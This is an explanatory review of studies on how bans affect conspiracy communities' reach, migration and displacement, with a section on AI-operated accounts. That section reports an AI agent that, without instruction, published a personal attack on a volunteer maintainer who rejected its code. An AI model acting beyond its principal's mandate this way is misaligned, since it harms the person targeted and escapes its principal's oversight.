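# Deplatforming conspiracy communities: the evidence on reach and migration, and whether it applies to AI-operated accounts

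## Deplatforming, reach and AI-operated accounts defined

Social media companies ban people who break their rules, and sometimes whole communities. This is usually called deplatforming. Conspiracy communities are among its best-known targets. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) defines a conspiracy theory as one that attributes major events to a deliberate scheme by a small group of influential people. A conspiracy community is a group of users who gather around such a theory. QAnon followers, for example, believe that a secret cabal conspired against Donald Trump.

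Since about 2017, researchers have studied, in various forms, whether a conspiracy community loses reach or moves somewhere else when a platform bans its largest accounts. Nearly all of this research covers accounts that people run. Whether the findings hold when an AI model runs the account is a newer question, and the answer depends on the definitions of deplatforming, reach and AI-operated accounts.

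Reach means how many people see an account's or a community's content. Outsiders can rarely count views, so most studies use a stand-in such as posts, shares or searches. Endorsement means visible approval, such as a like, an upvote or a retweet. A critic who quotes a post to mock it adds to its reach without endorsing it.

### What a platform removes

*How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) defines deplatforming as removing, banning or suspending a user. It classes milder measures separately, such as showing a post to fewer people or cutting off its advertising income. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) also includes temporary limits on what a user may do. A finding about "deplatforming" can therefore concern anything from a lifetime ban to a short suspension or restriction.

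Who or what is banned matters more than how long the ban lasts. The simplest case is a ban on a single influencer. When six platforms banned the broadcaster Alex Jones, his followers kept their accounts and could go on posting. When Reddit closed r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum, in 2018, its members lost the forum but could still use the rest of the site. Monti and colleagues describe two decisions each member then faced, whether to stay on Reddit and whether to join the rebuilt community on Voat, a Reddit clone with almost no moderation.

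A platform can also remove many accounts at once, as Twitter did with about 70,000 QAnon accounts in January 2021. A sweep of that size removes prominent accounts along with many of the accounts that shared their posts.

Removing a whole site is different because no single company controls it. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021) describes how Google and Apple removed the app of Parler, a network popular with right-wing users, from their stores before Amazon stopped hosting the website. Vu and colleagues studied a 2022 campaign against Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, in which security firms, a domain provider and network operators withdrew their services one after another. They point out that the administrator of a standalone site holds all of its content and can restore it with another host. A banned Twitter user cannot restore their account on Twitter this way.

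### Why a few accounts carry so much

Banning single influencers makes sense only if some accounts matter far more than others, which is usually the case. A post first reaches the followers of the account that published it, and each share carries it to the sharer's followers. An account with a large audience gets more shares, which bring it new followers and widen its lead. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) describes the resulting pattern on Twitter and Facebook, where many accounts publish links to unreliable sites but only a small group has its messages shared widely. An account that draws a large proportion of a community's followers, retweets or replies is called a hub.

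Researchers can find hubs by counting each account's followers or retweets. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2022) also considers the h-index, a measure first used to rate scientists. An account has an h-index of 10 if ten of its posts have at least ten retweets each. One viral post can't produce a high score, so the measure favours accounts that spread material steadily.

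Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026) test such measures in *Unmasking Superspreaders* with what they call a dismantling analysis. They delete accounts from a stored set of retweets, starting with the highest ranked, and see what share of the retweets disappears. This is a good way to compare measures but a poor way to forecast the effects of a ban, because it can't show users opening new accounts, following someone else or leaving for another platform.

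### Where the reach can go

Migration, the most familiar of these reactions, means that banned users or their audience move to another platform. This is often a fringe platform, a smaller service with looser rules, such as Voat, Gab, Gettr or Parler. Displacement means that other existing accounts on the original platform gain the activity or audience of those removed, although Vu and colleagues use "platform displacement" for what Monti and colleagues call migration. Replacement means that the same operator resumes through a new or bought account. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), a study of Wikipedia, calls this ban evasion, and calls the banned account the parent and its successor the child.

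Simple bookkeeping ties these together. Let H be the reach of the banned accounts before the ban, and K the reach of the community's other accounts on the platform. Before the ban the community's reach was H + K. Afterwards it is

R = K + M + D + P

where K is what remains on the platform, M is what migrates, D is what other accounts gain through displacement, and P is what replacement accounts regain. The change is M + D + P − H, so a ban reduces the community's reach only if M, D and P add up to less than the banned accounts had.

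In an invented example, a community gets 100,000 views a day, 70,000 of them from its hubs. After the platform bans the hubs, their new channels on a fringe platform draw 15,000 views, rival accounts on the original platform pick up 10,000, and replacement accounts regain 5,000. Total reach is now 60,000, a fall of 40%. Studies that count correctly can still show different results, depending on what they cover. A study of only the original platform would show 45,000 views, a fall of 55%. A study of only the banned accounts would show a fall of 100%, and a study of the fringe platform would show a busy new community.

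The sum is true by definition, but its parts are hard to measure. K is the reach the remaining accounts would have had without the ban, which nobody observes. D can be negative, because small accounts that depended on a hub's retweets may lose their audience when the hub is banned. M should include only the reach gained elsewhere because of the ban, but many influencers had a second channel before the ban. Adding views across platforms also treats them as equal, although a view by a newcomer on a large platform may have very different consequences from one by a committed believer on Gab.

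Most studies measure only one or two of these terms. Monti and colleagues observe that earlier work examined effects within and between platforms separately. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) gives the main practical reason, which is that banned users are hard to track. A common workaround is to assume that the same username on two platforms belongs to the same person, but this misses anyone who picks a new name.

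*The Big Ban Theory*, a dataset by Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026), comes close to the bookkeeping described above. It sorts affected users' activity by whether it happened before or after the intervention, and inside or outside the moderated space. When a platform closes a forum, there is no later activity inside it to measure, so the outside data is essential. But the dataset covers the affected users, so it omits any outsider who takes over their audience.

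*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which measure interest in a person wherever that person now posts. These measures combine M and P into one figure and omit D, because people who have switched to a different influencer don't search for the old one's name.

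### Two ways to estimate what a ban did

Reach may fall after a ban because interest in the person was already fading, so the fall alone does not prove that the ban caused it. Most of the evidence depends on one of two research designs that deal with this problem.

An interrupted time series compares a measure after an event with the trend before it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, using Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places and monthly hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies. The researcher fits a line to the months before the ban and extends it past the ban's date. The extended line is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. With X equal to 0 before the ban and 1 after it, and t₀ the date of the ban, the model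 can take this form:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − t₀)X

Here Y is the outcome at time t, β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend before the ban. β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop at the ban, and β₃ measures any lasting change in that trend afterward.

The design is valid only if the earlier trend would have continued without the ban. It fails if another event affected the outcome at about the same time. This is a serious weakness for studying deplatforming, because platforms often act in the middle of a scandal. The scandal raises attention just before the ban, and attention would probably have fallen back afterwards anyway.

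Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. The researcher takes the change among banned accounts and subtracts the change among similar accounts that were free of a ban over the same period:

effect = (banned, after − banned, before) − (comparison, after − comparison, before)

If mentions of a banned influencer fall by 60 and mentions of comparable influencers fall by 20, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 40. A fair comparison is hard to find because influencers who attract bans differ from those who do not. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare banned influencers with influencers who were banned later.

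The central assumption is parallel trends, which means that without the ban, both groups would on average have changed by the same amount. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out two further conditions that are important for bans. The first is that the treatment has no effect before it starts. Facebook broke this condition in 2019 when it announced the removal of two far-right influencers in advance, which critics complained gave them time to direct followers elsewhere. The second is that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, and displacement violates it. Suppose a banned influencer loses 60 mentions and the comparison influencers gain 20 because his audience has turned to them. The formula then gives a fall of 80, which treats the part of the community's reach that survived as extra evidence that the ban worked.

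### Who or what runs the account

All of this assumes that somebody owns the account and minds losing it. That is less certain for automated accounts, and the word "bot" is too loose to show whether it is true of a given account. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) notes that people have applied the word to web crawlers, chatbots and characters in early online games. California's Business and Professions Code (2024) defines a bot more narrowly, as an automated account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, but this definition still covers two quite different kinds of account.

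A scripted bot follows rules its author set in advance, such as retweeting every post with a certain hashtag, and its output is repetitive. Kramer and colleagues argue that platforms can permanently suspend bots without side effects because a bot is not a person with a right to free expression.

A person who uses AI to draft posts is still an ordinary user for the purposes of a ban, because they decide what to post and have a reputation and a following to lose.

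In an AI-operated account, a model chooses and writes the posts and replies, and no person approves each one. Wang, Lin and Wang (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe such accounts adapting their language and behaviour, which a script cannot do. The model is the operator, meaning whoever or whatever runs the account from day to day. The principal is the person or organisation answerable for the account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes the agent's authority as derivative, meaning that it acts for the account holder and only within the holder's permission. One principal may coordinate a large number of these accounts, which researchers call an AI swarm.

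A ban on an AI-operated account does not automatically extend to its principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's observation that no system yet exists for identifying and registering AI agents. A platform may therefore know which account broke its rules without knowing who is responsible for it or how many other accounts that person has. This matters mainly for P in the accounting of reach.

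An agent may also act beyond its principal's instructions. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and a long personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The person behind the agent later said anonymously that they had told it to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, but had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. Shambaugh calls this person the operator, although the agent ran the account and the person was its principal.

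These cases are hard for an outsider to tell apart. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the person had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it without an agent. He had studied the episode closely and had the person's own account of it. A moderator working through a queue of reports would have much less information.

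There are also accounts that people and software take turns in running, which *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) calls cyborgs.

Scholars disagree about how far a principal is responsible for an agent that exceeds its instructions. *Acting with AI* (2026) would make liability depend on how much autonomy the person knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding people responsible will not be enough, because agents will pursue goals in ways their principals cannot predict. For the same reason, the threat of a ban cannot lead a principal to stop a post they did not know was coming, though it might affect what they do next. MJ Rathbun's principal left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

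## What happens to a banned figure's following on the same platform

Researchers know most about what happens on the platform that issued the ban, because they can see posts there from before and after it. These posts can show whether followers fall silent, rivals benefit or banned people return under new names, but not what happens to activity that moves elsewhere.

### Three bans on Twitter

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) examines three men whom Twitter permanently banned. Alex Jones had about 899,000 followers when Twitter banned him in September 2018. Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right commentator, had 338,000 in July 2016, and Owen Benjamin, a comedian who promoted antisemitic conspiracy theories, had 123,000 in April 2018. The researchers collected 49 million tweets from the six months before and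 after each ban. Only about 1.7 million of these mention the men, and the rest come from collecting everything their most enthusiastic supporters posted, on any subject.

To the daily count of posts about each man they fitted an interrupted time series:

log(expected posts on day t) = c + αt + βi

Here c is the starting level, α is the trend, and i is 0 before the ban and 1 after it. Because the model uses logarithms, the ban's effect as a proportion is e^β − 1. For Jones, β was −2.06, and e^−2.06 is about 0.13, so posts about him fell to about 13% of the level expected from the trend. Across the three men, posts fell by about 92% on average. The number of people posting about them fell by about 90%, as did the number posting about them for the first time.

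| Change after the ban | Jones | Yiannopoulos | Benjamin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about him | −87.3% | −90.5% | −97.6% |
| Posts about him, relative to a similar account | −63.6% | −81.0% | −78.8% |
| Supporters' posting on any subject (median) | −9.3% | −10.0% | −18.5% |
| Supporters' toxicity score (median) | −1.2% | −12.5% | −3.8% |
| Supporters who posted significantly more / less | 934 / 1,234 | 1,845 / 2,506 | 62 / 168 |

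The 92% is a fall in mentions of Jones by both supporters and opponents. The search terms included both #FreeAlexJones and #BanAlexJones. Jhaver and colleagues found a surge of posts just before each ban, many of them from opponents demanding it, and those demands stopped once Twitter had acted. People also had no account left to reply to, and tweets mentioning Jones's handle fell from 520 a day to 3. Both effects would lower the count even if his supporters thought no less of him.

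The second row of the table adjusts for Twitter-wide trends by adding a similar account that stayed on Twitter, such as the Drudge Report for Jones. The researchers picked these accounts from the handles mentioned most often in tweets about the banned man. Because they share his audience, they are also the most likely to gain attention when he is banned, which would exaggerate the ban's effect. Attention to them changed little, so any exaggeration is probably small.

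Discussion of the men's ideas declined less than mentions of their names. Jhaver and colleagues tracked 20 keywords associated with the three, and 13 became less common after the bans. Tweets about Sandy Hook, the school shooting that Jones called a staged operation, fell by 16%, and #pizzagate fell by 48%. Four of Jones's nine keywords rose. The biggest rise, 90%, was for #qanon8chan, although daily use of that tag dropped from 159 tweets to 58. The tag was already fading before the ban and then fell by less than its trend implied, so the model counts this as a rise. A single keyword's result therefore depends heavily on how well a straight trend line fits its use.

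Supporters were people who had posted about the man at least ten times before his ban. Their posting fell by 12.59% on average across the three cases, and the toxicity of their posts fell by 5.84%. The toxicity scores come from Google's Perspective software, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Most supporters' scores did not change significantly, and the median for Jones's supporters fell only from 0.162 to 0.159.

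These supporter figures are the weakest part of the study because they have no comparison group. People chosen because they were very active before a certain date will tend to be less active after it, with or without a ban. Jhaver and colleagues argue that a Twitter-wide trend is unlikely to explain falls after three bans on different dates, but this selection effect would produce a fall after any date. Although activity fell on average, nearly a third of Jones's supporters posted significantly more after his ban.

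### Eight accounts in Arizona

A large fall in posting after a ban could reflect only the loss of the banned accounts' own posts. Simeone and Corman separated that loss from changes in other accounts' posting in a study of a Twitter campaign about the 2020 presidential vote.

On 27 July 2021 Twitter suspended eight accounts that promoted an audit of the vote in Arizona and similar audits in other states. None belonged to a celebrity, and Tucson Weekly (2021) reported the next day that nobody knew who was behind six of them, which used the name "War Room". Simeone and Corman (2025), in *Network Ripple Effects*, collected about 381,000 tweets on the Arizona audit from the month before the suspensions and the month after. They drew a network for each month, in which every account is a point and every retweet, reply, quotation or mention is a link. They then made a trimmed network by deleting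 the suspended accounts from a copy of the first month's network.

An invented example shows what the trimmed network adds. Five accounts, A to E, discuss the audit. B, C and D retweet A. B also retweets C, and D retweets E. Twitter then bans A, and in the following month D and E stop posting about the audit.

| Network | Accounts | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| Trimmed (before, without A) | B, C, D, E | 2 |
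| After | B, C | 1 |

The "after" network has three fewer accounts and four fewer links than the "before" network. One account and three links disappear between "before" and "trimmed", an unavoidable result of Twitter deleting A. The other two accounts, D and E, and the last link disappear between "trimmed" and "after", even though D and E were free to continue.

Simeone and Corman trimmed the network in a dismantling analysis like that of Kramer and colleagues, but unlike Kramer and colleagues, they could compare the result with what people actually did.

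In Arizona, almost all of the loss came from accounts that went quiet without being removed. The right-leaning cluster shrank by 78%, from 6,380 accounts to 1,395, although Twitter had removed only eight of them. The left-leaning cluster, where Twitter had removed none, shrank by 15%, from 2,623 to 2,223. Simeone and Corman also looked for accounts that retweeted the same posts within ten seconds of each other, a sign of automation or coordination. They found only ten, so the accounts that went quiet probably belonged to real people.

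They also scored accounts on two measures devised by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. An "authority" is an account that active sharers link to, and a "hub" is one of those sharers, which is nearly the reverse of what "hub" usually means. Hub scores in the right-leaning cluster had been concentrated in its top 20 accounts, and that concentration collapsed. So the campaign lost its core sharers as well as the accounts they had been sharing. The remaining campaign depended on a few well-known verified accounts, such as that of Wendy Rogers, an Arizona state senator.

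The typical vocabulary also changed after the suspensions, from "ballots", "forensic" and "retweet", when people were recruiting others to publicise the audit, to "suspended", "comply" and "Gab". Conspiracy theories survived, but Simeone and Corman found them more diffuse, with vaguer calls to action.

The trimmed network doesn't account for the possibility that interest in the audit might have faded in August anyway. The 15% fall on the left gives only a rough idea of how much, since the two camps were reacting to each other. The researchers also found tweets by searching for the audit by name, so someone who moved on to another stolen-election theory would drop out of the data even if they posted as much as ever. Even so, a loss of nearly 5,000 accounts after eight suspensions is good evidence that a ban can lead people who weren't banned to stop posting.

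### A map of QAnon

Twitter removed about 70,000 QAnon accounts in January 2021. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, had mapped 13,856 closely connected accounts that used QAnon hashtags in spring 2020. According to Graphika's *DisQualified* (2021), 8,859 of them, or 64%, were inactive by 21 January. The most connected accounts posted 70–80% fewer tweets within days.

Much of that fall occurred because deleted accounts can't tweet. The starting point was also unusually high because activity had spiked on 6 January, the day of the Capitol riot. Graphika had no equivalent of the trimmed network, so its tweet counts can't show how the remaining accounts responded.

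The map shows more about the network's structure. Many of the removed accounts had connected groups that otherwise had little contact, and removing them left isolated splinter communities. QAnon accounts had also connected Trump supporters to the core of the American movement against Covid-19 vaccines. In Graphika's separate map of that movement, QAnon accounts made up 17% of the total, and nearly half of them went inactive.

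Another 4,997 accounts in the QAnon map stayed active. Those with the most followers in the network mainly posted in support of Trump and avoided QAnon terms. They may have held milder views all along, or they may have learned what to avoid. Graphika had seen such learning after a crackdown in July 2020, when believers replaced letters with numbers in hashtags and recast their claims about satanic abuse as a campaign to protect children. By that October, 85–95% of the mapped accounts were still active. The contrast with January suggests that a community mostly learns from a patchy crackdown how to avoid the next one. It is disputed whether the January sweep also limited the spread of what remained. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that virality rose even as activity fell.

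### What the remaining audience sees and shares

Counts of posts leave out people who read without posting, who are the majority of most audiences. Facebook can see what those people read, and Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, used its internal records to study six occasions when it removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and outsiders can't check the data on individual users.

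Thomas and Wahedi followed 26,359 people who had recently viewed or engaged with the removed members' posts. Facebook acted against the organisations at different times, depending on how quickly its investigators could gather evidence. This let the researchers use difference-in-differences, comparing each audience with the audiences of organisations that Facebook had not yet acted against.

These people saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day before the removals and nearly half an item fewer afterwards, a fall of roughly 10%. That is modest next to Jhaver and colleagues' 92%, but the amount of hateful material of any kind that reaches the audience is a more important measure. People still saw less hate when Thomas and Wahedi left out everything the removed members had posted, which is evidence against displacement and replacement. If rival groups had taken over the audience, or the old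 leaders had come back under new names, people would have seen more hate from other accounts.

Facebook's software classified what was hateful, and it could miss disguised language. Thomas and Wahedi got similar results with a list of slurs, phrases and organisation names, which could also miss disguised language.

The reaction depended on how close people had been to the organisation. Those who had seen the least of its material saw less hate and posted less of it. At first, the quarter who had viewed the most saw more hate, posted more of it and engaged more with one another, but within two months they too had fallen below their expected level. A researcher who looked only at devoted followers in the first few weeks would have concluded that the removals had backfired.

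Thomas and Wahedi attribute the result to removing all the leaders at once. Members who return find no surviving account to regroup around. They also have to change how they write to avoid detection, which makes it harder for old contacts to recognise them. The study can't confirm this because it includes no case in which Facebook removed leaders one by one.

Twitter's suspensions of individual vaccine sceptics give some idea of how a banned figure's followers behave afterwards on the same platform. Duskin, West and Bak-Coleman (2023), in *Suspensions of prominent accounts minimally impact platform engagement*, studied six accounts that Twitter suspended in 2021 for Covid-19 misinformation. For each account, they chose the 50 users who had retweeted it most and 50 who had retweeted it moderately often. They then compared each user's posting in the month after the suspension with a forecast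 based on that user's earlier posting.

After four of the six suspensions, neither the most engaged nor the moderately engaged users meaningfully changed how much they posted on subjects other than Covid-19. On Covid-19, the most engaged users posted less after four suspensions and more after one, while the moderately engaged posted less after two and more after one. The increase came while Covid-19 cases were rising, so the news may have affected posting more than the ban did.

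Duskin and colleagues also asked where the followers' retweets went, using a measure called Shannon diversity:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of retweets that goes to account i. H is high when people spread their retweets evenly over many accounts and low when a few accounts get most of them. H barely changed after the suspensions, which rules out a large shift towards more varied sources but doesn't show whether displacement occurred. Suppose the banned account had half of a group's retweets and two others had a quarter each, which makes H about 1.04. If a fourth account, also run by a vaccine sceptic, takes over the banned account's entire half, H is still about 1.04.

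These results fit poorly with the fall in supporters' posting that Jhaver and colleagues reported. Duskin and colleagues point out that Jhaver's team selected supporters by their posts about the banned man, whereas their own study used people interested in Covid-19, which was in the news every day. That explanation is plausible, because fans have less to post about once the man is banned, while people worried about vaccines still have plenty to discuss. Duskin and colleagues also suggest that removing accounts with millions of followers might have a larger effect than removing accounts with several hundred thousand. The earlier figures give little support to that idea, because Benjamin had the smallest following of the three men and his supporters' posting fell the most.

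### Bans as proof, and "minion accounts"

The strongest evidence against bans on a single platform comes from Facebook during the pandemic. *De-platforming disinformation* (Innes and Innes, 2021) examines the bans of two British conspiracy theorists. David Icke, who has claimed since the 1990s that a hidden elite is leading humanity into a fascist world state, had 800,000 followers on his page when Facebook removed it on 30 April 2020. Kate Shemirani, a nurse who became known for opposing vaccines and lockdowns, had 54,000 followers when Facebook removed her profile in September 2020.

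In the week after Icke's removal, public posts naming him rose by 84%, from 2,833 to 5,220. Some were news reports, but supporters also took pride in the ban and treated it as proof that he had frightened powerful companies. A campaign asking people to share his material in ten places drew about 35,000 interactions during May.

Seven months later, Innes and Innes found 64 active pages and 40 groups using his name, many with his photograph. They call these "minion accounts", meaning accounts that continue a banned leader's mission without the leader's direction. This differs from replacement because other people run the accounts. Their reach counts as displacement, meaning reach gained by other accounts, even though some of them are new.

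The number of accounts makes the recovery look more complete than it was. Only 18 of the 64 pages were created in 2020, although ten of those appeared in May, right after the ban. Together the pages and groups had about 324,000 followers and members, with people who joined several counted more than once. That is about 40% of the following Icke lost, and much of it predated the ban. Interactions on the largest page peaked around the time of the ban and then declined, but two of the most active public groups kept growing into 2021, one of which had started in May 2020.

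Shemirani had no such network, and posts about her dropped sharply in the two months after her removal. The drop is harder to interpret because police arrested her at a London protest the day after Facebook acted, which drove attention up just before it fell. Her following then began to revive. Supporters shared about ten videos of her on Facebook in October and November combined, then more than 60 over the next two months. Three of the pages that spread her material were Icke's minion accounts. She also returned briefly in November under an anonymous account, which is replacement in the strict sense.

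Innes and Innes conclude that there is little reason to think such bans control the flow of disinformation over the medium term. Two cases without a comparison group are too little evidence for a conclusion that broad. Their 84% figure covers one week, while Jhaver and colleagues measured six months, and Thomas and Wahedi saw a backlash that faded within two months. A burst of attention followed by decline would fit all three studies. Innes and Innes do establish that supporters can rebuild part of a following on the same platform, and do so faster if they already have pages in place.

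### No direct measure of endorsement

None of these studies measures what happens to likes or retweets of a banned hub's own content, mainly because Twitter deletes a banned account's tweets. Jhaver and colleagues count mentions, and their supporter figures cover posts on every subject. Simeone and Corman combine retweets with replies, quotations and mentions, so a supporter's retweet and an opponent's insult both count as links. Duskin and colleagues count retweets, but only to measure how widely followers spread them. Thomas and Wahedi count views of hateful material, which measure reach, and combine reactions with comments, posts and tags.

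Innes and Innes come closest to measuring whether a ban reduces approval of the banned person, because minion accounts repost that person's material and people's responses are visible on Facebook. But their totals combine likes with comments and shares, and include any public post that names the person, even hostile ones. A direct test would follow copies of the same videos or articles before and after a ban and count the likes on each. Without one, it is an inference that bans reduce approval of a banned figure and not just discussion of him.

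The evidence also comes from only a few cases, most of them involving famous people. Jhaver and colleagues included only accounts with at least 100,000 followers and a real name, and Innes and Innes chose their two people for their prominence. When a platform bans famous people, they get news coverage, which helps cause a backlash, and they have supporters willing to run pages for them. An obscure account is less likely to have either the coverage or the supporters. The anonymous accounts in Arizona are the main exception, and the effect on the people around them was among the largest in any of these studies.

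Data from a single platform can't show whether someone has lost interest or left for Gab. Jones asked his supporters to follow him to his own website, Infowars, and some of the fall in their tweeting may be due to people who did. Facebook, YouTube and Apple had also banned him a month before Twitter did, so the decline on Twitter may be partly due to those bans. Material also returns to the platform through links to other sites. Of 221 posts that Innes and Innes examined from Icke's minion accounts in the month after his ban, 94% linked to other sites and sources. In June 2020 Icke published an article on his own website claiming that vaccines cause infertility, and people shared it on Facebook about 2,000 times.

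## The January 2021 Twitter ban and why its studies disagree

Several research teams have studied Twitter's January 2021 ban, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile. Depending on the study, misinformation fell, neighbouring communities spread more of it, or users became more partisan for a few weeks and then less so. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted and for how long.

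### The ban

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to try to overturn the presidential election. Twitter suspended Trump's account for 12 hours, then banned him permanently on 8 January. The company cited the risk of further incitement, as Arbel reported in *Twitter permanently bans Donald Trump due to risk of inciting violence* (2021).

Twitter began removing QAnon accounts the same day, and by 12 January it had suspended more than 70,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter blocks 70,000 QAnon accounts after U.S. Capitol riot* (2021), the company said that in many cases one person ran a large number of accounts, so the suspensions affected far fewer than 70,000 people. From 12 January Twitter also stopped users from replying to, liking or retweeting posts that broke its election rules. Other companies acted that week too, including Amazon, which stopped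 hosting Parler.

*A network-based approach to QAnon user dynamics and topic diversity* (2021) reports that by August 2021, more than half of the users in a large pro-QAnon cluster had lost or closed their accounts. That was 25,318 users, compared with 653 in the anti-QAnon cluster.

Twitter's July 2020 crackdown had been much smaller, removing about 7,000 accounts. *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021) found that tweets containing QAnon keywords then dropped sharply, but the total activity of QAnon accounts did not. Accounts opened after the crackdown produced less than 3% of the community's tweets. Both results fit Graphika's observation that believers stayed on Twitter and disguised their vocabulary.

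### A fall among people who kept their accounts

The best-known study of the ban is *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024). It followed a panel of more than 500,000 active US users whose accounts matched voter registration records. The matching confirms that the users are real people, so the panel probably contains few of the accounts that single individuals ran in bulk.

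The researchers counted tweets and retweets by a panel of Twitter users that linked to websites known for misinformation. Between 8 and 12 January, Twitter banned 1,361 members of the panel, about one in 400. Those users had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. David Lazer, who led the study, says in Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6* that sharing of misinformation links fell by about 50% after the ban.

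These figures allow a rough version of the trimmed network that Simeone and Corman built for Arizona. If the banned users had shared 24 of every 100 misinformation links, deleting those users would leave 76. The actual number after the ban was about 50, so users whom Twitter had not banned must have cut their own sharing by about a third. This suggests that they accounted for about half of the fall, although the estimate is approximate because the two percentages may cover slightly different periods.

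Many of those people had followed a banned account, as had 26.4% of the panel's remaining members. Danelski (2024), in *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*, reports that these followers had shared misinformation links more often than the panel average before the ban and less often than average afterwards. The change showed up in their retweets. Some of it would have happened even if no follower had changed their mind, because nobody can retweet a post that Twitter has deleted.

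The decline was steepest among the heaviest sharers of misinformation. About 600 people made up the top 0.1% in the months before the riot, and their number fell by more than half. The number of QAnon sharers in the panel fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. McCabe and colleagues found that many of the misinformation sharers Twitter had not banned left the platform anyway.

In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), the deplatforming researcher Manoel Horta Ribeiro called the study methodologically strong. But he said that users may have moved to other platforms, where more sharing could offset the fall on Twitter.

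### Two days between the riot and the ban

The abstract of a talk by one of the study's authors, Esterling (2022), in *Deplatforming Right-Wing Extremists on Twitter Following the January 6 Insurrection*, names the design as a sharp regression discontinuity. This compares an outcome on either side of a cut-off, here a date:

effect = misinformation just after the ban − misinformation just before it

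Most influences on what people share change gradually, so a sudden jump at the cut-off probably has a sudden cause. The design resembles an interrupted time series focused on the days around the break, and both fail if something else changes at the same time.

Several other things changed around the time of the January 2021 bans. The riot came two days before the first bans, and it could have made people drop the stolen-election claim out of shock or fear of the police. New limits on retweeting arrived as the sweep was ending. The dispute over the election was also nearing its end, because Congress had confirmed Joe Biden's victory. Miller and Hendrix describe the study's finding that misinformation sharing fell immediately after Trump won in 2016, but stayed relatively high from November 2020 until the riot. The contested result had kept it going, so part of the fall in January 2021 might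 have come without any ban.

McCabe and colleagues conclude that the ban reduced misinformation but say they can't identify by how much. The abstract of Esterling's earlier talk described the reduction as substantial. Banned users certainly shared less, since they had no accounts. It is an inference that the ban also reduced sharing by their followers, though a reasonable one given the size and timing of the change.

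People can also share less without changing their minds. In *Social Media vs. Democracy*, Müller, Schwarz and Shen (2026) found that pro-Trump users posted fewer toxic political messages and fewer "Stop the Steal" messages after the riot and the deletion of Trump's account. But donations to pro-Trump causes and these users' private beliefs about the election barely changed.

### Growth in neighbouring communities

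The ban looks much worse in the study by Broniatowski and colleagues. They collected more than 400 million tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, posted by 6.7 million accounts between February 2020 and December 2022. An algorithm sorted the accounts into 25 communities according to who retweeted whom. The communities included one of right-wing leaders, which contained Trump's account, one of right-wing influencers and one of right-wing commentators.

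For each community the researchers measured its share of all the tweets that the 25 communities posted that day. They then used the earlier trend to forecast what that share would have been, and expressed the difference as an odds ratio. If a community's share is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and

odds ratio = odds of the observed share ÷ odds of the forecast share

A ratio of 1 means the community's share matched the forecast, a lower ratio means its share was smaller, and a higher ratio means it was larger. The last column below converts each ratio into a share, using a hypothetical forecast of 10%.

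| Community | Period | Odds ratio | Observed share if the forecast was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing leaders, including Trump | January–February 2021 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| Right-wing leaders, including Trump | March 2021–November 2022 | 0.36 | 3.8% |
| Right-wing influencers | March 2021–November 2022 | 3.58 | 28% |
| Right-wing commentators | March 2021–November 2022 | 2.74 | 23% |

Retweets per follower, the study's measure of virality, rose in all three communities. The size of the rise is unclear because the paper's main text gives 12% for influencers and 88% for commentators, while a chart caption gives 70% and 30%. The average quality of the websites the communities linked to fell by 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

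Vaccine sceptics followed a similar pattern under a different policy. From March 2021, Twitter gave users who broke its Covid-19 rules up to five strikes before banning them. The community of prominent American sceptics included six of the "Disinformation Dozen", leading opponents of vaccines whom campaigners wanted banned. That community's share of tweets fell below the forecast, while the shares of sceptical doctors (odds ratio 4.93) and Canadian sceptics (5.31) rose well above it. The sceptical communities' combined share of vaccine tweets rose from about 25% to about 60%.

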